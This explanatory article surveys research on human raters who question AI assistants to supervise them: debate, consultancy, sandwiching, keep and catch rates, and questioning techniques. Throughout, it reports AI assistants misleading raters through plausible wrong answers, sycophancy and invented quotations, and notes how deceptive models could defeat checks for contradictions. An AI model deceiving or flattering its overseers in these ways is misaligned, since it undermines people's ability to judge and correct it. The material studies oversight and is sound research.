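# Questioning skill and strategy among human raters who supervise AI outputs

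## Raters who question an AI assistant

A human rater judges an AI system's output, for example by deciding which of two replies is better or whether a sentence in a reply is true. Developers use these judgements to train and evaluate AI systems. In the simplest setup, the rater looks at the output and decides without help. Researchers have also tried letting the rater question an AI assistant before deciding. The assistant's answers may draw on far more knowledge of the subject than the rater has, but they may also be wrong.

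Developers rely on raters to train AI systems because nobody knows how to write precise rules for what people want. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes the usual method, in which people answer many questions about which of two outcomes is better, a second model learns to predict their answers, and the developer optimises the AI system to score well with that second model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known version. This training rewards whatever raters approve of, so if they cannot tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one, it rewards plausibility. A system trained this way can end up misleading people without any intention to deceive.

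Raters may struggle to answer a question well for several reasons. People have biases, which quick answers bring out. They may also lack the necessary knowledge. Irving and Askell give the example of deciding whether a particular injury amounts to malpractice, which requires knowledge of both medicine and law. Other problems, such as designing the best transit system for a city, take more reasoning than anyone can do in one sitting. These difficulties get worse as AI systems improve. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on research at Google DeepMind, describes a crossing point beyond which people can no longer supervise well enough to keep up with what models generate.

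AI already outperforms human raters on some tasks. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The average rater was right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI rater with a search engine. Models also sometimes beat human experts on medical questions in *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of correct and flawed solutions that specialists have checked.

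Developers have at least two reasons not to hand the rating over to AI. The people in Jain and colleagues' study still did better than the AI rater on the sentences where the AI was least confident. And a developer who lets one AI system certify another needs some reason to trust the certifier. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that know or can do more than their supervisors, and letting the rater question an assistant is about the simplest way to do it.

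### A surgery question

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that put raters in this position. The researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on surgery, contract law, evidence law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They took the surgery questions from a textbook of clinical cases and cut the answer options down to one right and one wrong.

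In an invented question of the same kind, an elderly man arrives at hospital with sudden pain in his belly and back, and his blood pressure is falling. The rater is asked whether the surgeon should operate at once or order a scan first. Without medical training, she can see a case for both, because scanning first sounds careful and falling blood pressure sounds urgent. Before talking to the assistant, she has to state how likely she thinks each option is to be right, and with so little to go on, she enters close to fifty-fifty.

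In this experiment, participants could question GPT-3.5, in a version that OpenAI released in March 2023. They were warned in the instructions that it was right most of the time but not always. They could type whatever they liked, press a button to submit the original question, ask for a new reply, or reset the conversation, which erased the assistant's record of what it had said. They could not search the web. They spent about seven minutes on each question.

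Suppose a rater asks the assistant and it answers "scan first", with a fluent paragraph of reasons. Accepting that answer would not be foolish, because the researchers chose each person's four questions so that the assistant's direct answer was right on exactly three. Someone who copied it every time would therefore score 75%. But nothing in the paragraph shows whether this is the question the assistant got wrong.

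She might ask which illnesses could cause these symptoms, what falling blood pressure means in each of them, and how long a scan takes. The replies might help her work out whether the patient can safely wait, but they might also contain new mistakes, and she has no independent way to check them. At the end she enters a new pair of probabilities. She has been told that a confident wrong answer counts as much worse than an uncertain one. She can fail either by accepting a wrong answer or by talking herself out of a right one.

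### Questioning compared with reading

Other experiments give the rater a static critique, a fixed text of arguments or criticism that the rater cannot question. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants read an answer from GPT-4, a stronger model, and then did their own research online. One question was which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. GPT-4's answer went through the two options phrase by phrase and based its whole case on the claim that the verb in the first means "cry" and the verb in the second means "scream". A reader who doubts that claim cannot ask follow-up questions about it, and one who has doubts about something the answer omits, such as word order, gets no help from it.

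A good critique raises issues the rater would never have thought to ask about, which is a large advantage of reading one. But someone or something else has chosen those issues. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small feasibility study in which four people rated a scientific paper with the help of one detailed AI-written critique. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have steered all four raters to the same selection of issues, or it may equally have pointed them to the same real flaws. The comparison is too small to tell which.

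A rater who can ask questions can address her own doubts, and the other side can learn from her questions what she has not understood. Irving and Askell discovered the second benefit by accident. They held an informal debate between two experts in theoretical computer science, one honest and one lying, with a layperson as judge. They kept the judge's part to a minimum, and the judge picked the liar. The judge had misread the question from the start, and the honest expert, unaware of this, never corrected an error that would have been easy to correct. In the next debate they let the judge ask questions throughout. Many were basic requests for definitions (one was "What is a qbit?"), and every judge identified the honest debater. Two informal debates on different questions prove very little, but the first shows how a small misunderstanding can go uncorrected through a long text.

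A rater who questions an assistant has to know what to ask. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a conversation in which the questioning went wrong. The participant had to say which style of leadership got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment, and the correct answer was authoritarian leadership. The participant used a technique that others in the study had found helpful, which was to give the assistant answer options as separate true-or-false statements and start a new conversation each time. The assistant, a chat model built by Anthropic, replied "false" for both hands-off and authoritarian leadership. The participant chose democratic leadership and moved on.

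But the two replies are inconsistent. According to the first, hands-off leadership had produced the least work and democratic leadership the most. According to the second, authoritarian leadership was the least effective, and "participative" leadership had beaten the democratic kind. A further question about either point might have shown that the assistant had the facts wrong. The participant did not ask one, although they were allowed to and the inconsistency was visible on the screen.

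Letting raters ask questions may not make them more accurate overall. Recchia and colleagues cite earlier work by Akbir Khan and colleagues, who had an AI argue for an answer to a judge and found little difference in accuracy whether or not the judge could ask questions.

### The main experimental designs

Experiments in this field share a handful of designs, and a rater's score means little until one knows which design produced it.

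Sandwiching is the most general of them. The researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than the non-expert raters but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts check the results at the end. Ajeya Cotra proposed the idea in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues worked it out in detail. They use her example of a language model trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, along with a great deal of outdated and debunked material, and ask whether people with no medical training can get it to give only sound advice. The surgery experiment is a cheaper variant that uses known correct answers instead of experts.

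In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer that the researchers have assigned to it, and the rater may question the AI. The AI usually has a 50% chance of being assigned the correct answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) explain in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this simulates a worst case of RLHF, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

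In open consultancy, the AI argues for whichever answer it prefers, as in the surgery case. Fabien Roger, who coined the term in 2024, meant a harsher setup in which the AI is also trained to convince its judge, but Kenton and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues use the looser sense. Under ordinary consultancy, always agreeing with the AI and always disagreeing with it both score 50%. Against an open consultant that is right three times in four, always agreeing scores 75% and always disagreeing scores 25%, so a habit of suspicion that does no harm in ordinary consultancy would greatly reduce a rater's accuracy.

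Debate adds a second AI that argues for an opposing answer, and the rater, called the judge, decides between them. In Irving and Askell's example, two AIs debate where to go on holiday, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The AIs raise both the problem and its solution, so the judge does not need to think of either. Debate's proponents hope that each side gains by exposing the other's false claims, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

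In an interactive debate, the rater who judges it can question the debaters as they argue; otherwise the rater only reads what they wrote. Even if the rater asks nothing, the opposing debater has a motive to attack the weak points of a wrong answer. Consultancy, interactive or not, has no opposing debater, so the rater must find those weak points alone, which makes it the harder test of a rater's questioning.

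### Are people good enough as judges?

All of these designs assume that the person at the end of the process can use what the AI systems produce. Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that nobody knew whether people could, and that only experiments on people would settle the question.

They reasoned that debate amplifies whatever the judge brings to it. A strong judge can follow an argument she could not have invented, check it for consistency and against a few facts she can verify, and so reach answers she could not have reached alone. If a judge enjoys hearing her prejudices confirmed, a system trained to win will learn to confirm them. They suspected that debate works for judges above a certain level of ability and fails below it, but said this was only an intuition. The threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them, and they did not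 claim to know which side of it most people are on.

AI systems in 2019 could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed testing debate with people in every role. Their requirements for a fair test still apply now that AI systems do the arguing. The researchers must know the true answer without the judge knowing it, and the false answer must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, since otherwise asking the judge directly would be enough. The judge must also be able to check some of what the debaters say, which rules out questions such as the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw.

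When people stand in for AI debaters in an experiment, a question can work on them that would fail on an AI. In one of Irving and Askell's games, two debaters could see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge could not. Irving and Askell noticed that a judge could spoil the game by giving each debater fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, since the honest debater can list them easily and the liar struggles to invent them that fast. The question works because people find it hard to lie quickly, and there is no reason to expect the same of an AI. Later experiments raise a similar concern, because GPT-3.5 is much weaker than the systems that developers now need to supervise, and questions that work on it may fail on them. Irving and Askell's main fear was that an experiment would approve a method that later failed.

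They listed open questions about judges, including how well people judge without training, whether ability in one subject carries over to another, and how to tell good judges from bad ones. These questions become more specific when a rater can question an AI assistant. What is questioning skill, and how could anyone measure it separately from subject knowledge or a general habit of distrust? Which questions draw out information that improves the final judgement? Do successful raters use questions to test a hypothesis, and how do they know when to doubt a reply? How much does it help to know the subject already? How widely do raters differ, and can training narrow the gap? If it can't, does oversight by questioning work only for a few skilled raters?

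## What questioning skill is and how to measure it

Questioning skill is the ability to ask questions whose answers improve the final judgement, whoever makes it. The definition separates asking from judging because a rater has to draw information out of the assistant and then decide what to believe, and she can do one well and the other badly. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the participant who got the leadership question wrong had drawn out two contradictory replies. Someone else reading the same screen might have noticed the contradiction, but an ordinary accuracy score records only that the participant was wrong.

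Scores also depend on what the rater knew beforehand. A retired surgeon could get most of the surgery questions right without asking the assistant anything. Bowman and colleagues' participants did better with an assistant than either they or the assistant did alone, and Recchia and colleagues suspect that prior knowledge helped. They reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who went beyond one exchange with the assistant were less likely to be right. Participants could have produced much of the gain without any skill at questioning, by answering the questions they knew and accepting the assistant's answers to the rest.

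Still, working well with an AI does seem to involve more than knowing the subject. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) summarises a study by Riedl and Weidmann, who estimated people's abilities from the pattern of questions they got right. They found that the ability to solve problems with an AI was statistically distinct from the ability to solve them alone. People who were good at working out what others think did better with the AI but no better by themselves. However, this ability covers everything a person does with an AI, so a high score could reflect skill at questioning, reading answers or prompting.

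Prompting is the hardest of these to distinguish from questioning. Skilled prompting makes a model's output more accurate, for instance by telling it to work through a problem in steps. Skilled questioning helps whoever has to decide whether the assistant is right. One conversation can do both. Recchia and colleagues' participants reached the right answer 72 times when the assistant's direct answer had been wrong, but in 20 of those cases the assistant had switched to the right answer during the conversation and kept it, so the participants only needed to agree. One way to check for this is to score the assistant's last answer alongside the rater's. If the two are equally accurate, the conversation may have improved the assistant's answers without the rater adding anything.

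### Keep rate and catch rate

On questions with two options, three numbers are enough to work out a rater's accuracy. The assistant's own accuracy, p, is the share of questions it answers correctly. The keep rate, k, is the share of its right answers that the rater accepts, and the catch rate, c, is the share of its wrong answers that she rejects. Since there are only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. So:

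accuracy = p·k + (1 − p)·c

A rater who always accepts the assistant's answer has k = 1 and c = 0, and scores p. This is the deference baseline, and a rater who scores below it would have scored higher by accepting every answer.

A rater who keeps 90% of right answers and catches 60% of wrong ones scores 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 82.5% with an assistant that is right 75% of the time. That is 7.5 points more than she would score by always deferring to the assistant. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, she scores 88.5%, which is 6.5 points less than she would score by deferring. The table shows her results on 1,000 questions with assistants of different accuracy.

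| Assistant's accuracy | Right answers she rejects | Wrong answers she catches | Her accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75 | 150 | 82.5% |
| 85.7% (6/7) | 86 | 86 | 85.7% |
| 95% | 95 | 30 | 88.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 6 | 89.7% |

The rater does better than deferring to the AI only when she catches more wrong answers than she rejects right ones, or (1 − p)·c > p·(1 − k). The break-even value of p is c / (c + 1 − k), which for her is 0.6 / 0.7, or 6/7.

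So the same skill can go from helping to hurting as assistants improve, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to wrongly reject. A developer who tracked only her accuracy would see it rise from 82.5% to 88.5% and might conclude that oversight was getting better. To match the 95% assistant's accuracy while still catching 60% of its errors, she would have to cut the share of right answers she rejects from 10% to about 3%.

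"Harm" here means lower accuracy, with every mistake counting the same. A developer who wants raters to find a few dangerous answers may accept losing some right ones. The calculation also holds k and c fixed, but both will probably change as the assistant improves. A better assistant may explain its right answers more clearly, which would raise the keep rate, but its remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would lower the catch rate.

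There is some evidence that people become less inclined to correct an AI that far outperforms them. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), which analyses seven clinical case studies, calls this a "dominance trap". If raters respond to better assistants in the same way, the catch rate will fall as errors become rarer.

Researchers have measured rates close to those in the example. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge questions about science fiction stories they had not read. In the consultancy version, a human consultant who had read the story could reveal short quotations from it. Dishonest consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time, so the catch rate was 0.6. Overall accuracy was 74%, so if half of the consultants were honest, as the researchers intended, the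 keep rate was about 0.88.

When GPT-4 was the consultant, the judges rejected 87% of its wrong answers but accepted only 74% of its right ones. GPT-4 was poor at defending a false answer, and Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who never caught it lying might still not trust it when it was honest. If the judges had kept the same rates with an assistant that was right more than 77% of the time, they would have been right less often than if they had always deferred to it. But the rates might well have changed, because a judge who knows that the consultant is arguing for a wrong answer half the time has good reason to be suspicious, and would presumably be less suspicious of a more reliable one.

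The assistant in the surgery experiment was usually right, and participants had lower keep and catch rates than the judges who faced human consultants. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly, and 72 of them answered it correctly, a catch rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies a keep rate of about 82%. At those rates, the break-even point is about 68%, which is below the assistant's accuracy of 75%.

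Accuracy doesn't measure how confident the rater was. Michael and colleagues also measured how much the probability that a judge gave to the correct answer changed over a session, on a logarithmic scale. Going from 50% to certainty gains one bit. Going from 50% to 90% gains 0.85 bits, but ending at 90% on the wrong answer loses 2.3. A rater who is always 90% sure and right three times in four therefore gains less than 0.06 bits per question on average. With human consultants, the judges gained 0.01 bits per round, compared with 0.09 in debates between people. The judges with consultants were right 74% of the time, but their confident mistakes cancelled out almost all of the gain from their correct answers.

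All of these numbers reflect both asking and judging, and a rater can raise her catch rate by being suspicious of everything. It helps to record what she believed before the conversation. Campagner and colleagues classify decisions by whether the person was right at the start, whether the AI was right, and whether the final decision was right, which gives eight patterns. The most interesting pattern for questioning is the one where the person and the AI both start out wrong but the final decision is right. Campagner and colleagues associate it with an extreme aversion to algorithms, which makes sense when a person sees only the AI's verdict. A rater who can ask questions has a better way to reach the right decision, because the assistant may contradict itself or mention a fact that counts against its answer. She might also have changed her mind by luck, so a few such cases are only weak evidence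 of questioning skill.

### Giving the conversation to another judge

A more direct way to separate asking from judging is to have someone else judge the finished conversation. If people with no skill at interrogation can find the truth in it, their success is due mostly to the questioner.

Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information*, did this with people suspected of cheating. Students played a quiz for cash with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. At one point the researcher left the room, which gave the students a chance to look at the answers. Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, describes the interviews that followed. In the first experiment they took about four minutes. The interviewer, who trained police and soldiers in interrogation, asked the students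 how they knew the answers they got right, how they would have cheated, and what they thought their partner would say when questioned next.

This interviewer questioned 33 students and judged all of them correctly. Levine and colleagues then showed the tapes to 136 other students, who were right 79.1% of the time. In a second experiment, five US federal agents with different styles of questioning conducted 89 interviews. They correctly judged whether anyone had cheated in 97.8% of the interviews, and who had done it in 95.5%. Another 34 students watched a random sample of 36 of these interviews and were right 93.6% of the time. For comparison, Levine (2023) gives 54% as the typical average in studies of lie detection.

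The students came close to the agents' accuracy without asking any questions, which suggests that the tapes contained most of what the agents knew. But much of that information was confessions, and it takes little judgement to recognise a cheater who has confessed. All four cheaters in the first experiment confessed, and the agents obtained confessions in 34 of the 40 cheating cases in the second. The small number of cheaters also made the first interviewer's perfect score easier to achieve, since calling all 33 interviewees honest would have scored 88%.

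Skill at getting confessions may not carry over to AI assistants. Levine and colleagues' first interviewer threatened an investigation if a student had cheated to sabotage the study and suggested that cheating for the money would be less serious. Their interviewers got no false confessions, but a rater who presses an assistant can't count on the same result. A mistaken assistant has nothing to confess, and pressing it may only bring out sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the truth. It may then give up a right answer as easily as a wrong one.

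Other experiments varied the questions in the interviews and measured how well people judged the answers. Levine had 81 South Korean students assess English-language interviews with Americans. Their accuracy was around 30% with some types of question and as high as 65% with others. On a choice between two possibilities, 30% is worse than guessing, so the answers must have misled the students. An interview can therefore leave a judge worse off than no interview. Levine, Blair and Clare, in *Diagnostic Utility*, report six studies in which subtle differences in questioning moved accuracy reliably above or below chance. *Active Deception Detection* adds that merely asking questions gives results similar to passive observation, so counting questions can't measure questioning skill.

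Ordinary watchers also limit this design, because they may miss information that the questioner has obtained. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, measured a similar gap in a task where readers could not ask questions. They gave people and AI models pairs of finished answers, one written by a person and the other by a GPT model, and asked which was which. When the answers came from GPT-5, a simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors could separate the two sources with 92.5% accuracy. Human readers did only modestly better than chance, and GPT-5 did far better than people on the same pairs. The text contained information that people missed. If watchers miss information in a transcript in the same way, the questioner gets no credit for good questions.

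In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), 20 primary care doctors and AMIE, a chatbot built on Google's PaLM 2 model, used text chat to question actors playing patients. The actors followed 149 scenarios with known diagnoses, and specialists judged AMIE's diagnoses more accurate than the doctors'. To find out why, the researchers had AMIE make diagnoses from the doctors' conversations. It was about as accurate as it had been with its own conversations, and still more accurate than the doctors. So the doctors had asked for about the right information but used it less well than AMIE did.

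The researchers also cut the conversations short at various points and had AMIE diagnose from what was left. Accuracy levelled off within the first ten turns, and it was similar at every point whether a doctor or AMIE had asked the questions. This method can compare how quickly questioners get the information they need, which a final score doesn't measure. There are two reasons to be cautious about applying the result to raters. Another AI model graded these diagnoses, although its grades followed the same overall trends as the specialists'. The patients were also played by actors with a fixed set of symptoms, so a doctor who asked about chest pain got a usable answer, whereas a rater who asks an assistant about its mistake may get an answer that is also wrong.

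Researchers can also read failed conversations to work out what went wrong, as Michael and colleagues did with the roughly 25 human consultancies that ended in a wrong judgement. In 52% of them, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 20%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from an honest consultant. Although a failure could fall into several categories, these figures suggest that judges went wrong more often by failing to draw out evidence than by overlooking clear arguments. The researchers knew the correct answers, which makes missing evidence look more obvious than it was to the judge. Some consultants might also have kept hiding the evidence whatever the judge asked.

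### Having a model imitate the questioner

Recchia and colleagues tried to do without human judges. They hoped to find participants whose questioning was good enough for an AI to learn from, and offered a £6 bonus to anyone whose method worked when a model copied it.

They tested this with GPT-3.5, the model the participants had questioned. For each of 72 new questions, they showed GPT-3.5 one of a participant's conversations on the same topic and told it to imitate the human's strategy. GPT-3.5 got 75% of the questions right without help, and a participant earned the bonus if imitation raised that by at least ten percentage points. Since the model and the new questions were the same for everybody, participants could gain little from being knowledgeable or good at judging. Any difference in their results should have come mainly from their conversations.

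No participant earned the bonus, though the best participant's conversations brought GPT-3.5 to 84.9%, 0.1 points below the bonus threshold. Because that was the highest of 192 scores, it was probably partly due to luck.

Even that near miss may have had little to do with skilled interrogation. When GPT-3.5 answered without help, it had to name the correct option straight away. When it imitated a participant, it wrote out a conversation before answering. Language models often do better on hard questions if they write out intermediate steps first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting that needs no interrogator. The best participant had held particularly long conversations with the assistant, so the model imitating them probably wrote a lot before it answered. Recchia and colleagues also make the comparison to chain-of-thought prompting. They think the extra steps gave the model a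 chance to correct itself, and they doubt that the participant had found an especially good way to evaluate its claims.

The instructions support the same conclusion. The researchers told GPT-3.5 to continue the chat log until it reached a preferred answer, so it apparently wrote both the human's questions and the assistant's replies. A model can notice a mistake this way, but the process is closer to prompting than to a rater finding out whether to trust somebody else's answer. A model that already reasons at length before it answers would have less to gain.

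The test also doesn't prove that none of the participants could question well. GPT-3.5 may have imitated them poorly, especially with only one conversation to learn from. A good questioner chooses each question based on the last reply, and a model can copy the style of the questions without choosing them that way. The ten-point threshold was also a rule for paying bonuses, so a participant whose questions were worth five points counts as a failure, the same as one whose questions were worth nothing.

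A fairer test would control for length, either by having GPT-3.5 write the same amount of ordinary reasoning before each answer or by having it imitate equally long conversations by participants who did badly. If GPT-3.5 still did better when imitating the best participant, the questions would explain some of the improvement.

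## Kinds of question and what each can reveal

Bowman and colleagues give the fullest account of what raters ask an assistant and why. Their participants wrote pages of notes about which questions had worked.

The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic had used RLHF to train it to be helpful but not to be harmless. Participants used it to answer two sets of four-option questions. MMLU consists mostly of practice questions for exams, from high-school to professional level. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on stories of about 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes, so they had to rely on the assistant, which received the whole story at the start of the conversation.

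Five people worked on each set. The analysis covers four from each group, because the fifth did far better than the others without help. Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, and saw the correct answer after each one. This feedback let them learn which ways of asking worked, but a rater overseeing a real system would not get it.

| | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
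|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant reasoning in steps, best of 20 attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Rater with assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four raters with assistant, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

For the best-of-20 scores, the assistant wrote out its reasoning 20 times, and a second model trained on human preferences picked the best attempt. On MMLU, the assistant's prompt also began with five solved questions. Raters with the assistant scored about ten points above the best-of-20 scores, and 18 points above the deference baseline on both sets.

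Their confidence also rose, from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. But when the four raters' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on only 81% of MMLU questions and 88% of QuALITY questions.

Conversations on MMLU averaged 10.9 turns and two resets. On QuALITY, with the clock running, they averaged 6.3 turns and almost no resets.

The notes describe what participants believed had helped. Bowman and colleagues did not test the techniques against one another, so the notes cannot show how much each one added.

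### Facts, definitions and reasoning steps

Participants learned to trust the assistant's facts but distrust its long chains of reasoning, especially when they involved arithmetic. Many therefore asked for specific facts and definitions before asking about the question as a whole.

One MMLU question concerned a widower who sold farmland to a developer under a deed that limited any later subdivision to single-family homes on lots of at least two acres. The rater had to identify the type of legal provision. The rater first described the case without listing the options, and the assistant called the provision a restrictive covenant, which was not one of them. After a reset, the rater asked what a negative covenant was, then an affirmative covenant, then a covenant for quiet enjoyment. The rater learned that a negative covenant is a promise not to do something, which fitted the deed. The rater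 pasted in the full question only at the end, after another reset, and the assistant correctly chose "negative covenant".

Asking for definitions before asking the assistant to choose an option can expose a mistake in applying the facts, because the rater can check whether the answer follows from the definitions. One participant wrote that this habit had kept them from getting "primed into believing false answers". Bowman and colleagues connect this to earlier research by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people working with an AI did worse if they saw its answer before trying the problem themselves.

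Asking for the facts first also means that the assistant has no earlier answer to match. Bowman and colleagues warned participants that the assistant was very unlikely to contradict itself, and that if it made a mistake, it would often change its later replies to fit it.

None of this helps if the assistant gets the fact itself wrong and the rater can't tell. She also has to know which facts to ask for. The law question made this easy because its four options were the four terms to look up. A surgery question that offers only "operate" and "scan first" doesn't list the illnesses that would make one choice better than the other.

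Asking for reasoning steps helps in a similar way. A rater who can't solve a problem herself may still notice an arithmetic error or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the previous line. One participant noted that the assistant could do calculus but was poor at arithmetic, so it made sense to look for mistakes in the sums.

But asking for steps can also prompt the AI to give a better answer, as the best-of-20 scores suggest, without the rater detecting any error. If she can't check the steps, they may only make a wrong answer more convincing. Bansal and colleagues found that simple explanations generally made people trust an AI too much, which harmed their joint performance.

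### Separate true-or-false questions

When participants put each option to the assistant as a separate true-or-false statement, the resets between statements kept it from simply matching its earlier replies. On a four-option question, the assistant should label exactly one statement true. If it labels none or more than one true, at least one reply is wrong.

One participant thought the format also improved the replies, because it left the assistant less occupied with "inventing plausible context to sell the answer to me". Participants tended not to use the technique on QuALITY, perhaps because asking about four options separately would have taken too much of the five minutes.

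The failed conversation about leadership styles shows the danger of testing only some of the options. The participant never tested two of the four: democratic leadership, which they chose, and a mixture of the hands-off and democratic styles. If the assistant had called all four false, the participant would have known that they could not safely choose by elimination. But if it had called democratic leadership true, the participant would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

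The participant may have been leaning that way already. Their opening question asked generally about the experiment, and the assistant had replied with a favourable description of the democratic group. Asking for narrower facts first might have avoided this priming.

### How much a contradiction is worth

Suppose an assistant is right on 75% of questions. A rater asks about each question in several ways and looks for contradictions. She finds one in 10% of the cases where the assistant is right and in 50% of the cases where it is wrong. With these invented rates, 1,000 questions would turn out like this:

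| | Contradicts itself | Stays consistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 75 | 675 | 750 |
| Assistant wrong | 125 | 125 | 250 |
| Share of answers that are right | 37.5% | 84.4% | 75% |

A contradiction lowers the probability that the assistant is right from 0.75 to 0.375, and consistency raises it to 0.84. The check works because a wrong assistant contradicts itself five times as often as a right one. A diagnostic question is one that right and wrong assistants tend to answer differently. If both contradicted themselves 30% of the time, a contradiction would leave the probability at 0.75.

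How she should respond to a contradiction depends on the number of options. With two options, she should reject the assistant's answer when the assistant contradicts itself and accept it otherwise. This gets 675 + 125 = 800 questions right, five percentage points better than always deferring. With four options, the assistant's answer still has a 37.5% chance of being right after a contradiction, while each of the other three has about a 21% chance if she knows nothing else about them. The contradiction should therefore lower her confidence and prompt more questions, but should not by itself change her choice.

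If the assistant were right 95% of the time and contradicted itself at the same rates, an answer with a contradiction would still be right 79% of the time. Rejecting it would usually be a mistake, even with only two options.

Checking for contradictions fails when an assistant is consistently wrong. Suppose its errors come from false information that it learned in training and repeats every time. It then never contradicts itself when it is wrong, but suppose it does so in 10% of the cases where it is right. A rater who rejects contradictory answers will discard 75 of 750 right answers and catch no wrong ones. The consistent answers will be right only 73% of the time, while she believes the figure is 84%.

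More resets don't solve this problem, because a reset erases the conversation but not what the model learned in training. If the rater runs the check twice and treats the results as independent, two consistent results will raise her estimate to 91%, even though the second check may mostly repeat the first.

Recchia and colleagues found some evidence that contradictions help in practice. In 40 of the 72 cases where a participant answered correctly despite GPT-3.5's wrong direct answer, the participant had elicited contradictory information from the model, worked out the right answer from its replies to different questions, or done both. In another six, the participant answered correctly without having learned anything useful.

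These counts don't show how strongly a contradiction suggested that GPT-3.5 was wrong, because Recchia and colleagues analysed only the conversations that had ended well after a wrong direct answer. We would also need to know how often GPT-3.5 contradicted itself when it was right, which is the rate that the 10% in the example stands for.

Recchia and colleagues themselves doubt that simply looking for contradictions will keep working. They expect it to fail against a model that deceives competently or one whose false beliefs are consistent with each other.

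### Quotations and established facts

On QuALITY, raters could check the assistant's claims against the story, which was a better check than the assistant's own replies. One participant's most reliable method was to ask a question and then request a quotation from the passage that contained the answer. A quick text search would show whether the quotation was real. Paraphrases could also help, because they often included a distinctive term to search for, such as "radium gun".

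Questions whose answers can be checked against the story expose invented events and quotations, even when the assistant repeats them consistently, because they don't appear in it.

However, a genuine quotation may not support the claim. In one conversation, the rater had to say what a space patrol captain had lost, besides money, by spending an evening at a pleasure palace. The assistant replied that the evening had distracted him from his duties and let a space pirate escape. As evidence, it quoted a long passage about a letter from the woman he loved and a dancer who did not interest him. The passage did not mention the pirate's escape. A rater who only confirmed that the passage was in the story would not have learned whether the claim was true.

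This rater kept asking questions to test the other options. In one, the captain had missed a call-out and a Martian had mugged him, so the rater asked whether anyone ever mugged the captain. The assistant began with "Yes" but then described the captain's revenge on the pirate, which involved no mugging. In another, the captain had gone into rehab, which the assistant denied. The rater chose the correct option. If an option contains two claims, disproving one is enough to reject it. But the rater has to read the whole reply, because here the "Yes" alone would have supported a wrong option.

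A rater who reads every quotation carefully still sees only the ones the assistant chose, as the judges did with the dishonest consultants in Michael and colleagues' experiment. MMLU raters had an even harder task because they had no text to search.

Once participants had confirmed a fact, some built it into the next question. They would ask why a character called Maitland was not at the party, rather than whether he was there. They wanted details about something already established, without giving the assistant a chance to get the basic fact wrong again. Such questions stop an old error from coming back, and the details may give the rater something new to check, but the questions do little by themselves to expose errors.

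It is also risky if the rater is wrong about the fact. The participants found that the assistant sometimes went along with their misunderstandings, so it might well invent a reason why Maitland missed a party he had attended. The rater would then have a detailed story that seemed to support her mistake. Only facts she has checked against the text are safe to use in this way.

### Arguments for every option

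Bowman and colleagues also suggested asking for the best arguments for or against each option. A rater who has heard one fluent case tends to look for more support for it. The opposing arguments may include a fact missing from the first case, or show her that the assistant can argue just as well for an answer it doesn't favour.

Recchia and colleagues tested a version of this, the only technique on the list that has been studied in a controlled experiment. Before the conversation, half of their participants read two arguments written by a language model, one for each option. These participants were more accurate than the others on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. They also moved less towards GPT-3.5's answer overall. The average shift would have taken someone who started at 50% confidence in that answer to about 74%, compared with 83% for those who had not read the arguments.

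However, overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who had read the arguments also gave somewhat less accurate probabilities. The benefit on wrong answers came from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, so it needs repeating. Participants received both arguments without having to ask, whereas a rater who must request them has to think of doing so when one answer already looks convincing.

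Asking a model to argue for every option doesn't help a rater who can't weigh the arguments. A capable model can make a good case for almost anything, so a rater who knows nothing about surgery may read two persuasive paragraphs and still have no better idea which to believe.

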